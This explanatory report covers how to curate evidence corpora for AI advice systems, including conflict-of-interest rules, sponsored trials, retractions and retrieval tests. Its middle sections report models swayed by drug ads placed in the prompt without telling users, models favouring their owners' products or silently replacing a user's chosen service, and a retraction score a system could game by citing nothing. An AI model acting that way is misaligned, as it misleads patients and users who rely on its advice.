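Cochrane's rules for its authors go further than disclosure. Tovey, Macbeth and colleagues (2018), in *Cochrane’s plans to update its COI policy*, call declaring a conflict essential but sometimes not sufficient, because some conflicts bar a person from the review team. Under the policy that Cochrane (2020) adopted, authors disclose their interests when they register a title, before they start work. The first and last authors, who usually carry the most responsibility, must have no financial conflicts, and at least two-thirds of the whole team must also have none. Cochrane previously required only a majority, so the minimum for a team of five rose from three people to four.

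Guideline panels often let members with conflicts of interest stay but limit what they decide. For the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* on the gradual failure of transplanted lungs, committee members disclosed their interests before work began, and those with a potential conflict abstained from the affected votes. The librarian and the medical writer had no vote. Abstaining is a fairly weak safeguard if abstaining members may still persuade the voters.

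### TACIT

These rules cover the people who write reviews and guidelines, but reviewers also need a way to deal with conflicts in the trials they include. Lundh (2018) reported in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT) in Cochrane Reviews* that only 28 of 100 Cochrane reviews included funding or conflicts of interest in their assessment of bias.

*Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* describes a tool for checking trials for conflicts of interest more consistently, which Lundh, Boutron and colleagues developed with a working group of 20 experts. The tool guides reviewers through questions about a trial's funders and main academic researchers. They then decide whether there is "notable concern" about conflicts of interest in the trial as a whole, and whether they had enough information to judge. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts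 of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* offers an unpublished version with a spreadsheet application and invites feedback, so the tool may still change.

Suppose the trial of the rehabilitation app names the company as its funder but doesn't mention that the lead researcher owns shares in it, so a curator who reads only the paper would miss them. One of the studies behind TACIT found that a structured search beyond trial publications may help reviewers identify funding and researchers' conflicts of interest. The curator might find the shares in the researcher's declaration for another paper, and would then have two reasons for notable concern, the company's funding and the researcher's shares.

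Reviewers using TACIT need not exclude such a trial. They can compare trials with and without notable concern, or repeat the analysis without the trials that raised it. Similarly, a curator can store the TACIT judgement in a separate field from the risk-of-bias grade and run the fixed test questions with and without the flagged trials. If the advice on apps changes, the system's answers should disclose that the advice depends on trials with a commercial interest.

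### Scrutiny or exclusion

The main practical argument against excluding sponsored trials is how many there are. Hróbjartsson, in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, puts industry funding at 40% of all trials and 69% of drug trials. Authors have financial conflicts in 57% of all trials and 68% of drug trials. A corpus without these trials would contain little evidence on many drugs, so the model would rely on its original training data, which includes plenty of sponsored research. The researchers whom Lundh and colleagues interviewed thought that good management can minimise a funder's influence, so excluding every sponsored trial could also remove sound ones.

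*Reviewing ecosystems of evidence*, a 2026 paper on how commercial interests affect health, argues that reviewers should treat conflicts of interest like any other risk of bias. It gives the example of an overview of reviews on vaping among young people, in which the only review rated "high" on the AMSTAR 2 checklist had clear links with a tobacco multinational. A company that knows the checklist can satisfy every item on it. Similarly, Medical Xpress (2017) quotes Lisa Bero, a co-author of Cochrane's sponsorship review, as calling for tools that take the funding source into account, since reviewers had no validated way to detect these biases.

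There is good evidence for treating sponsored studies more strictly, because their results are more favourable for reasons that the usual grades miss. But a curator can't work out from the average effect how far to mark down a particular trial, and an automatic penalty would treat a careful sponsored trial the same as a rigged one. It would also give authors a reason to disclose less. For most subjects, it seems better to flag sponsored trials separately and compare the results with and without them than to apply a fixed penalty. Exclusion is easier to defend where there is plenty of independent evidence, or where an industry has a record of distorting research, as the tobacco industry does. In either case, the protocol should state the rule.

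### The drug-advertising experiment

A commercial interest can also reach the model directly, as text in its prompt. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, published as "Ad-verse Effects" in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. The team gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case appeared either alone or straight after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with the patient and treatment options unchanged. The team analysed 258,559 responses.

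In the main experiment in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), models chose between four drugs, with or without an ad that described one of them but did not ask the model to recommend it. The ad raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. The increase was more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%, and two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

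Few answers gave the reader any hint of this. In a subset of free-text responses, only 29.9% mentioned the ad, from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses in which the models chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for the others. The models' stated confidence did not change.

The ads mostly shifted the choice between acceptable options, so a test that only checks answers against guidelines would miss the effect. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly worse drugs. The shift could still matter to patients, for example if the advertised drug costs more, but the team did not measure costs, prescriptions or health outcomes.

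The experiment was also limited to model versions from February 2026, one ad placed directly in the prompt, and one question per conversation. The team did not test specialised medical services, so the figures do not show that any such service gives biased answers. Shryock says that grants from the US National Institutes of Health partly funded the study, while Jeannot says that it had no funding. A curator filling in the funder field would therefore have to check the paper's own funding statement.

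Omar and colleagues advise developers to test systems with and without promotional content, keep that content away from clinical advice, and disclose when a model has been exposed to it. Curators have to apply the same rule to documents, because a web page copied into a corpus may include advertisements, which the software may then split into passages like any other text. Curators should remove the advertisements before indexing and check whether "educational" articles from a commercial sponsor meet the inclusion criteria.

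Users can also partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models and found that adding a request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in all of them, except for sponsored products that could harm the user, where protection matters most. Few people would know to add such a request, so the system should include it by default.

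Keeping advertisements out of the prompt does not remove every commercial influence. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five models favoured well-known brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The models' choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and, in a simulation, raised costs substantially. A curator can't change what a model learned in training, but the system can be told to name active ingredients instead of brands.

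### How clinical AI services earn money

OpenEvidence, the company behind EvidenceGrade, shows how one service can combine several interests. Its service is free for doctors and funded by advertising. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*, drug and device companies pay for short video ads matched to doctors' searches. Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, told Health Tech World, in *OpenEvidence doubles valuation to US$12bn after funding*, that annualised revenue passed $100 million in 2025. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, put the company's valuation at $15 billion by October 2026. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that in December the company began offering hospitals free integration with their patient record systems.

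In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) states that advertisers can't influence its answers, that it marks ads clearly, and that its answer and ad systems are "fully unconnected". But if the ads follow what doctors search for, some information about the search must reach the ad system. That fits the policy only if the information never flows back to the answers. An outsider can't confirm this from a policy statement, but the company could have an independent tester run the same questions with different ads and publish any differences in the answers.

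Such a test is worthwhile because of how doctors use the service. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, summarises a study in *JAMA* of 271 million questions that US clinicians asked between January 2024 and June 2026. About a third concerned treatment, the kind of choice that ads shifted in Omar and colleagues' experiment. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field, where a doctor is less likely to notice if an answer favours one of two reasonable drugs for doubtful reasons.

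Licensing deals influence which documents an AI system can use in full. A statement alongside OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) mentions content agreements with *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics* describes the *JAMA* agreement as a multi-year deal for the full text of 13 journals. Full text lets a system quote methods and harms that an abstract leaves out, so a good trial in an unlicensed journal may be at a disadvantage. OpenEvidence says its answers draw on "the totality of evidence available", but the evidence available to it depends partly on which publishers have signed agreements. These agreements also give publishers an interest in the service's success. Three of the *JAMA* study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses content to the company.

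The licensed journals are probably better sources than most, and none of this shows that they are poor ones. A curator who relies on licences should publish a list of them with their dates, and test whether answers change when the AI system can use only abstracts from every journal.

EMARKETER reports that UpToDate, a competing reference service for clinicians, doesn't sell advertising. epocrates' *Editorial Policies* separate content that its medical staff write or select from content that companies fund. Charging for subscriptions rather than selling ads keeps advertisers' interests out, but excludes clinicians whose employers won't pay. According to Populer's summary of their viewpoint, Nina Singh and Michelle Mello accept that advertising widens access but ask for clear labels, strict limits on matching ads to specific questions, and outside oversight.

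Health advertising is now moving into general chatbots. Pennic (2026) reports in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* that WebMD Ignite is working with OpenAI to offer US health systems advertising in ChatGPT. A hospital that advertises there has an interest in what ChatGPT tells people about where to get treated.

A company can also favour its own products when no advertiser is involved. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review from October 2026, found evidence of this outside consumer health. In one study of code generation, seven models systematically favoured certain providers and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had specified. In another study, AI products linked to a model's owner ranked about 0.2 places higher than their benchmark scores justified. The review found only two relevant studies in consumer health. Neither showed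 systematic steering, but two studies are too few to rule it out.

### A disclosure form for curators

A curator's interests deserve at least as much attention as an author's, because one biased decision about criteria can affect thousands of answers. Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* for its groups is a useful model. Every year, staff and core volunteers declare their financial interests from the past 36 months. Governing board members' declarations cover the past ten years. The invented health service might adapt this as follows.

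| Interest to declare | Period | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, grants, shares, patents or speaking fees from an organisation whose product or service the corpus covers | Past 36 months | The person takes no part in criteria, screening, grading or source weights for that subject |
| A role in any candidate document or study | No time limit | The person takes no part in decisions on that work, on work that challenges it, or on criteria that would decide its fate |
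| Strong public positions, campaigning, or membership of a professional or patient group | Past 36 months | The person may take part, but doesn't settle disagreements on that subject alone |
| The system operator's advertising income, licences, investors and own products | Current, updated within 30 days of a change | The operator has no vote on documents, and users can read the declaration |

Everyone completes the form before the team writes the protocol, then renews the form each year. Someone outside the team, such as the health service's research integrity officer, reads the forms and decides who must stand aside, because a lead curator who made that decision would go unchecked. The service publishes the declarations, without private details such as home addresses, and the log for each document records who stood aside. People who later test the system fill in the same form.

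The lead curator and at least two-thirds of the team should have no financial conflicts, following Cochrane's rule for authors. A curator who stands aside because of a conflict should leave the discussion as well as the vote. If this leaves too few people, the service can bring in someone from a related field who knows how to appraise studies.

Non-financial interests are harder to handle. *Cochrane Survey*, a discussion on a patient forum, quotes Cochrane's editor in chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, as saying in 2019 that authors would declare relevant non-financial interests but would not be restricted by them. Critics on the forum called the distinction arbitrary, since reputation can be as strong a motive as money. They have a point, but nearly everyone who knows a subject well has a view on it. The invented service would lose the people who understand the question best if it barred every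 rehabilitation specialist who believes in exercise and every patient who has relapsed after it.

Team members defending their own earlier work is a narrower problem, and a rule can deal with it. Suppose a member once led a trial of graded exercise that recruited people under the older diagnostic criteria for ME/CFS. Keeping that person from assessing the trial would not be enough, because the team must also decide whether to admit studies that used those criteria. A member who had published an attack on the trial would have the same conflict in the other direction. Both can explain their reasoning in writing, and people with no stake in the trial can then decide.

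Disclosure forms record only what people choose to report, so the integrity officer could check a random sample of them each year against declarations in recent papers and, where they exist, public registers of company payments to doctors. This would catch forgotten consultancies more easily than friendships or favours, which *Reviewing ecosystems of evidence* also lists among hard-to-trace interests.

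The form carries over to law and personal finance with few changes, although Cochrane's figures for drugs and devices can't be used to estimate the size of the bias in those fields. A curator of financial sources should declare commissions and referral fees, and flag any investment-fund study that a fund manager paid for. In housing law, a firm that mostly represents landlords may write accurate commentary on eviction but leave out tenants' defences, so the corpus should record whom the authors represent. Official sources need a declaration too, because a government department that selects its own guidance has a stake in how its policies look.

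## Removing retracted, corrected and outdated documents

A document that met every criterion when the curator admitted it may fail them a year later. The journal may correct or retract (withdraw) it because of problems found after publication. Newer evidence may make it outdated, the body that issued it may replace it, and official health pages can change without notice.

Retractions often come late. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials, with a median of 21 months between publication and retraction. They also found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of these trials. Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of meta-analyses, and small meta-analyses were more vulnerable. Reviews whose conclusions depended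 on retracted trials were used in 157 guideline documents. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews are corrected after a retraction. A corpus with no retracted papers may therefore still contain guidelines whose advice depends on one.

Documents also go out of date even if they contain no errors. Cumpston and Flemyng (2024), in *Chapter IV* of Cochrane's handbook, cite a study of 100 systematic reviews in which the median time before a review needed updating was 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years and 7% were out of date when they were published.

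### Rules from living reviews

In a living systematic review, the team keeps searching for new evidence and adds it soon after it appears. Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, ask such teams to state how often they will repeat each step, what events would trigger an earlier update, and when they plan to stop. Each version has a number and lists any newly included or excluded study, with the reason. Between versions, a status notice can show whether the review is still active and whether new studies are waiting.

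A curator could adopt nearly all of this. The protocol for *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s disease*, which is typical, schedules a search every six months and extra updates after a major drug approval or pivotal trial. Searches can also be more frequent than published updates. Researchers maintaining a living review of e-cigarettes searched every month, and *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* reports 30 search updates but only three updates of the review itself.

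Update schedules are hard to keep. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, found that 13 of Cochrane's 25 living reviews on COVID-19 had never been updated by June 2023. Six reviews had a fixed schedule, and only one of them was updated on time. The 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still officially living were missing 119 potentially eligible trials, about as many as their authors had already assessed. Review authors blamed lost funding, other work and editorial delays. A curator is likely to face the first two, so the system should show users the date of the last check, and the protocol should specify what happens if the checks stop.

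### Corrected errors in training data

Even when a model draws on a perfectly maintained corpus, it still retains information from older documents in its training data. In October 2026, Gracia measured how many officially corrected errors remain in public datasets used to train language models (*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, 2026). Gracia preregistered each step and timestamped the plans in the Bitcoin blockchain, although for three steps the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results.

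For science, Gracia took 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 and searched for their titles and years in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers. This produced 12,651 matches. The first check of the matching rule fell short of its preset standard, with 25 of 30 matches correct, so Gracia kept the rule and measured its precision on 150 new cases. Of these, 145 were correct, which gives the estimate:

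12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229 retracted papers

That is about one in three of the papers searched for, and 48% in health and biology. In 115 of the 145 confirmed cases (79%), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Not all of these papers are false. The retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matches and fabricated or falsified data for 7%. However, they also cite plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and a plagiarised finding may still be true.

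The problem was worse in legal texts: of 2,082 corrected errors in EU law that Gracia could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were still in a legal training dataset in their original form. This figure depends on a search rule that Gracia changed after the first version failed its initial check. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 affected the substance of the law, or 20 if changes to a provision's scope, a debatable category, are excluded. For example, the French text of one directive gave the minimum period for keeping records as one year instead of two. Among general web pages collected for training, Gracia found copies of at least 124 of 1,764 legal errors and 60 of 2,321 verified errors in Internet standards. The count for standards drops to two under a stricter rule about dates.

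Gracia abandoned several measurements that failed their checks. The minimum count of 124 replaced an estimate of how widely the legal errors circulate on the web. Gracia also couldn't count the papers in peS2o that cite retracted work, because the collection contains almost no reference lists. In OpenAlex, a citation database, Gracia found instead that 212 of 397 retracted papers had citations dated at least a year after the retraction. A plan to classify how those citations used the retracted work also failed. Reporting these failures makes the remaining figures easier to trust. But one AI model, Claude, did almost all the reading and judging, and a law student checked only a few examples. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring software.

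Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about serious legal errors, without giving them any documents. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one. This doesn't prove that the errors came from the datasets, and a separate test found no sign that a model trained on the legal dataset favoured the erroneous versions. When Gracia showed the models both passages together, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage also had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected one at least 99% of the time.

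The labelled test was easy, since the prompt explained that one passage was a correction. Still, the result was far better than Yang and colleagues got by marking search results "low reliability", probably because the prompt already gave Gracia's models the right answer and the label only had to identify which text applied. Curators can supply that information with little effort.

### Whether models know that a paper was retracted

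Without such labels, models rarely identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted, and for 125 papers none identified the retraction. When they did identify one, the reasons they gave were usually partly or wholly wrong. False alarms were rare, with 28 in nearly 49,000 answers about other papers. A model's claim that a paper was retracted is therefore worth checking, but its failure to report a retraction is little evidence that there wasn't one.

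Tools that can search do better, but they are still unreliable. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none, and SciSpace included retracted papers without warning in its overviews of eight of the 15 topics. The team suggests that some research tools may rely on databases that are seldom synchronised with sources of retraction notices. They ran the tests in mid-2025, so current versions may do better.

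Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took conclusions from 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three models which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than two-thirds of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, mainly because it invented references in 82 answers. Naming the retracted paper was the correct response to these questions, so the fault was failing to mention the retraction.

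### Removing a claim from a trained model

A document can simply be deleted from a corpus, but to remove its claims from a model, developers must either retrain the model without the document or try unlearning, which is further training meant to erase specific knowledge. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, August 2026) tested whether unlearning removes a scientific claim or only the answers to particular questions about it.

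They extracted claims from papers in a public training corpus, wrote eight questions about each claim, and divided the questions into two sets with different wording. They then trained a model to forget the answers in one set and tested it on both. One of their methods, gradient difference, changes the model's weights θ as follows:

θ′ = θ − η*w*ᵣ∇*L*(retain) + η*w*𝒇∇*L*(forget)

Here *L* is the model's error on a set of questions, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the step size. Each step makes the model better at questions it should still answer and worse at those it should forget, and the two *w*s set the balance between these effects. A second method, NPO+RT, trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers while continuing to train it on the others. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for 141 claims from 91 retracted papers, along with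 scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Questions used in unlearning | Same claims, other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 58.8 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama, NPO+RT | 33.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference halved OLMo's score on the questions used in training, but the model could still answer most of the others, so it had kept the claims. NPO+RT lowered Llama's score on the other questions too, but the model also lost much of its general knowledge. The resulting score of 12.8% is lower than guessing would produce on questions with two to four options, which suggests that the model had learned to avoid the right answers or that training had damaged it. Both models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Paul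 and colleagues did not try methods that target a model's internal representation of a claim.

It may be better for a model used for advice to retain information about a retracted trial than to have it erased, because a patient who has read about the trial needs to know that the journal retracted it. A curator who can't change the model can at least put the retraction notice where the system will retrieve it.

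### A procedure for the corpus

Suppose a journal retracts one of the five supervised exercise trials in the invented long COVID corpus because the trial's data were fabricated. The health service could handle this as follows.

1. **Store identifiers.** The record for each document includes its DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles have, and its PubMed number. For reviews and guidelines, the service also stores the identifiers of the studies behind them.
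2. **Check on a schedule.** Every working day, software compares these identifiers with the Retraction Watch database and with the notices that publishers send to Crossref, the organisation that registers DOIs.
3. **Read the notice.** A person confirms the match, the type of notice and the reason.
4. **Mark the document.** The service takes the trial's text out of the search index, keeps a copy in an archive, and indexes a short notice giving the date of the retraction and the reason.
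5. **Save a new version.** The list of documents gets a new number and date, and the log records the change. The old list stays available.
6. **Correct what depended on it.** Reviewers redo the GRADE rating for fatigue with four trials and flag any guideline that relied on the fifth. Software finds past answers that used the trial and runs those questions again.

The daily check needs few resources. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it public, and Retraction Watch updates it every working day. Hamburg's technical university (TUHH, 2026) reports that the database listed more than 63,000 retracted articles by February 2026. Some entries have no DOI, so the software should also compare titles. The database covers corrections and expressions of concern (warnings about papers still in question) less completely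 than retractions, so the service should also check publishers' pages for its most important documents.

No single source is enough to identify retracted papers. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing* combined the lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science and found that all four agreed on only 3% of 49,924 publications. The sources disagreed on 21%. The copy a curator downloads may also have no warning. Retraction Watch's *'A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing'* (2024) describes a search for 441 retracted public health papers in 11 databases and other resources, in which fewer than half of about 2,800 records showed the retraction.

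A person needs to read each notice because software can confuse one type with another. Portenoy (2024) explained in *Retractions data update* that OpenAlex had wrongly labelled about 2,300 works as retracted when they had only corrections or expressions of concern. The reason for a retraction also affects what to remove. Cumpston and Flemyng tell reviewers to remove data that seem wrong or fabricated, report the removal, and check other eligible studies by the same researchers. If the journal retracted a trial because it was a duplicate, the original can stay.

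Silent deletion would be simpler, but it would leave the system with nothing to contradict what the model learned about the trial in training, and outsiders with no record to check. The archive is necessary because the original may disappear. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) notes that ACM, a computing society, moves removed articles into a "dark archive", so Retraction Watch may list papers that the public can no longer see.

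Tracing past answers that relied on these documents is the least familiar step. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* recommends that databases automatically alert researchers who have cited a paper when a journal retracts it. An advice system could alert its users in the same way if it logs the passages used in each answer. If an updated answer differs from the original in a way that could affect someone's health, the service should contact the user, or post a public correction if it has no contact details. The logs will contain sensitive questions, so the service has to limit how long it keeps them and who can read them.

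"Outdated" is a looser reason for removal than "retracted", and a curator could use it to remove unwelcome documents. The protocol should therefore define it, for instance as guidance that the issuing body has replaced or a review whose last search is more than five years old. Cochrane's reissued review of exercise for ME/CFS shows why the date of the last search is a better guide than the publication date to how current a review is.

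In law and personal finance, old versions are still useful. A tenant disputing last year's rent may need the law as it stood then, so each text needs start and end dates, and the system should search the version that applied at the time in question. Retraction Watch doesn't cover statutes, but the EU's legal database links each act to its corrections and to a consolidated text. For tax limits, the curator can set an expiry date when adding them to the collection.

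### The retraction-aware score

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score for how well an AI system handles retracted papers:

*R* = 1 − *U* / max(1, *C*)

The score is 1 − *U*/*C*, where *C* is the number of citations that support a claim in the system's output and *U* is the number of those that cite a retracted paper without a warning. If an answer about exercise cites five trials and one has been retracted, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 if the answer doesn't warn about the retraction and 1 if it does.

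An answer with no citations also scores 1, because *U* is 0, so a system could raise its score by citing nothing. It could also do so by adding other sources alongside a retracted paper. One retracted paper among 20 citations gives 0.95. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the medical literature would often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, and considers the score informative mainly on contested or fraud-prone subjects. A curator should therefore calculate it on questions for which retracted papers exist, and report how many answers had no citations.

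The score also doesn't reflect problems with a paper until a journal retracts it. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* reports that 20,784 papers had comments on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers, before they were retracted. The first comment appeared a median of 10 months before the retraction. A system that relied on those papers in the meantime would have lost no points. The score also doesn't count corrected errors, outdated guidance, or guidelines that rest on a retracted trial. A curator could count those guidelines separately by using the identifiers stored in the first step of the procedure.

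## Testing whether a curated corpus gives better advice

A curator can carefully screen, grade and update a corpus without improving the advice. Few researchers have tested whether careful selection helps, and no one seems to have compared a corpus built to systematic review standards with an otherwise similar one built without them. The closest tests also changed something else, such as the size of the corpus or how the system searched it.

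### Guide-RAG

In the *Guide-RAG* study, the closest direct test, DiGiacomo and colleagues compared six set-ups for answering 20 clinical questions about long COVID.

| Set-up | What the model could draw on |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | Only what GPT-4o had learned in training |
| Guideline | One US consensus guideline |
| Guideline and reviews | The same guideline and three systematic reviews |
| References | 110 works that the guideline cites |
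| PubMed | A database with more than 39 million citations |
| Web search | GPT-4o's own search, limited to peer-reviewed medical publications |

GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs, judging whether the retrieved passages supported each answer, whether the answer kept to the question, and how much it covered. A tie counted as half a win. Overall, the guideline with three reviews won 57.5% to 65% of its comparisons with the guideline alone, the references and PubMed. The overall comparison left out web search and no retrieval because they gave the judge no passages to check, so it can't show whether the best corpus was better than no corpus.

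On 20 questions, 65% is equivalent to 13 wins and 7 losses. If the two set-ups were equally good, the chance of 13 or more wins would be the same as for 13 or more heads in 20 coin tosses:

*P* = Σ C(20, *k*) / 2²⁰ for *k* = 13 to 20 = 137,980 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.13

If each side were equally likely to win, 20 comparisons without ties would split 13 to 7 or more unevenly, in either direction, 26% of the time. Passing the usual 5% threshold would take 15 wins. A score of 65% would be stronger evidence if most comparisons were ties, since six wins, 14 ties and no losses also give 65%. The lowest score, 57.5%, means three more wins than losses, which could be chance however many ties there were.

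A larger test of the same design would still provide little evidence about systematic review standards. An expert chose the three reviews for their comprehensiveness and recency, not by criteria fixed in advance, so clearly better answers would be evidence for that expert's judgement. A long COVID specialist wrote the questions, and if the same person chose the reviews, they may have suited the questions unusually well. The PubMed set-up combined keyword search with search by meaning, while the small corpora used search by meaning alone, so any difference in results could come from the search method as well as the documents. An answer that faithfully repeats a mistaken passage would also score well on the first criterion.

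In one example from the study, about problems with the automatic control of functions such as heart rate, the PubMed answer endorsed exercise training, citing a review that extrapolated from other diseases. Long COVID experts warn that standard exercise programmes may make symptoms worse. The answer based on the guideline and reviews said that any activity must be tailored to the patient. The PubMed answer made the mistake that the invented health service wants to avoid, but one example can't show how often a better corpus would prevent it.

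### Good documents and wrong passages

A well-chosen document can't improve an answer if the system retrieves the wrong part of it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US licensing exams. For each question, the team listed the facts an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in all. The experts looked for those facts in the 16 top-ranked passages, the passages the model cited, and the answer.

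Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions none did.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts present in the 16 passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Required facts present in the passages the model cited | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Factual answers without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
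| Factual answers with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

The exact size of GPT-4o's drop is uncertain, because it is 12 answers in 200 and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual. But the results show no sign of the improvement people expect from retrieval.

Retrieval seems to have done harm both by making models omit facts they would otherwise have mentioned and by introducing errors from irrelevant passages. When no retrieved passage contained a required fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages on the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of them. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined which dose was safe. A curator would have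 excluded the comic-book passages, but the ibuprofen study might well meet sensible inclusion criteria.

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the retrieval. They had the model write out its reasoning and used that as the search query, and they trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy on 2,374 exam questions, in percentage points, relative to the same model without retrieval.

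| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

The improved version beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested, but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with it than without retrieval. Strong models probably already know most of what these exams test, so the retrieved passages add little and can still mislead them. A curator who tests a corpus with a weak model may therefore see a benefit that disappears when the service switches to a stronger one. For this reason, Kim and colleagues recommend comparing the system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, retriever or corpus changes.

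They also varied the corpus for the two Llama models. Only the full mixture helped with every type of question. Medical references alone and Wikipedia alone each lowered accuracy on difficult published cases. A more strictly medical corpus was therefore no better than a mixed one, but these collections differed in subject matter and probably in size, not in how carefully anyone had screened them.

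When an answer lacks an important fact, a curator needs to know whether the fact is missing from the corpus or the search failed to find it. To find out, someone can search the corpus by hand for a sample of the missing facts. If the corpus contains most of them, stricter inclusion criteria won't help, and the curator should change how the software splits up or searches the documents.

### Changing only the guideline

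A corpus should be more useful for recommendations that are new or that differ between countries, since models are less likely to have learned them. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested both kinds. Software turned recommendations from 436 entries in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into patient cases. The recommendation had recently changed in 630 cases and differed between the US and international editions in 731.

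Seven Gemini models wrote management plans for these patients. Without any documents, they followed the updated recommendations 70.9% of the time on average. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and giving them the updated entry added 15.0. Every model did worse with the outdated entry than with no entry. The results for regional differences were similar. On international cases, the international edition added 18.9 points and web search added 4.2, while the US edition sharply reduced the models' scores.

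This experiment is the clearest evidence that the choice of documents changes the advice, because the models and cases stayed the same. It also shows that an outdated guideline can be worse than none, which is a good reason to maintain a corpus or shut it down. But BMJ Best Practice supplied both the documents and the correct answers, so the experiment measured how well models follow a document they receive, not whether following it helps patients. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the seven models tested, also graded the plans, although its grades matched physicians' exactly on 89% of a 200-case sample.

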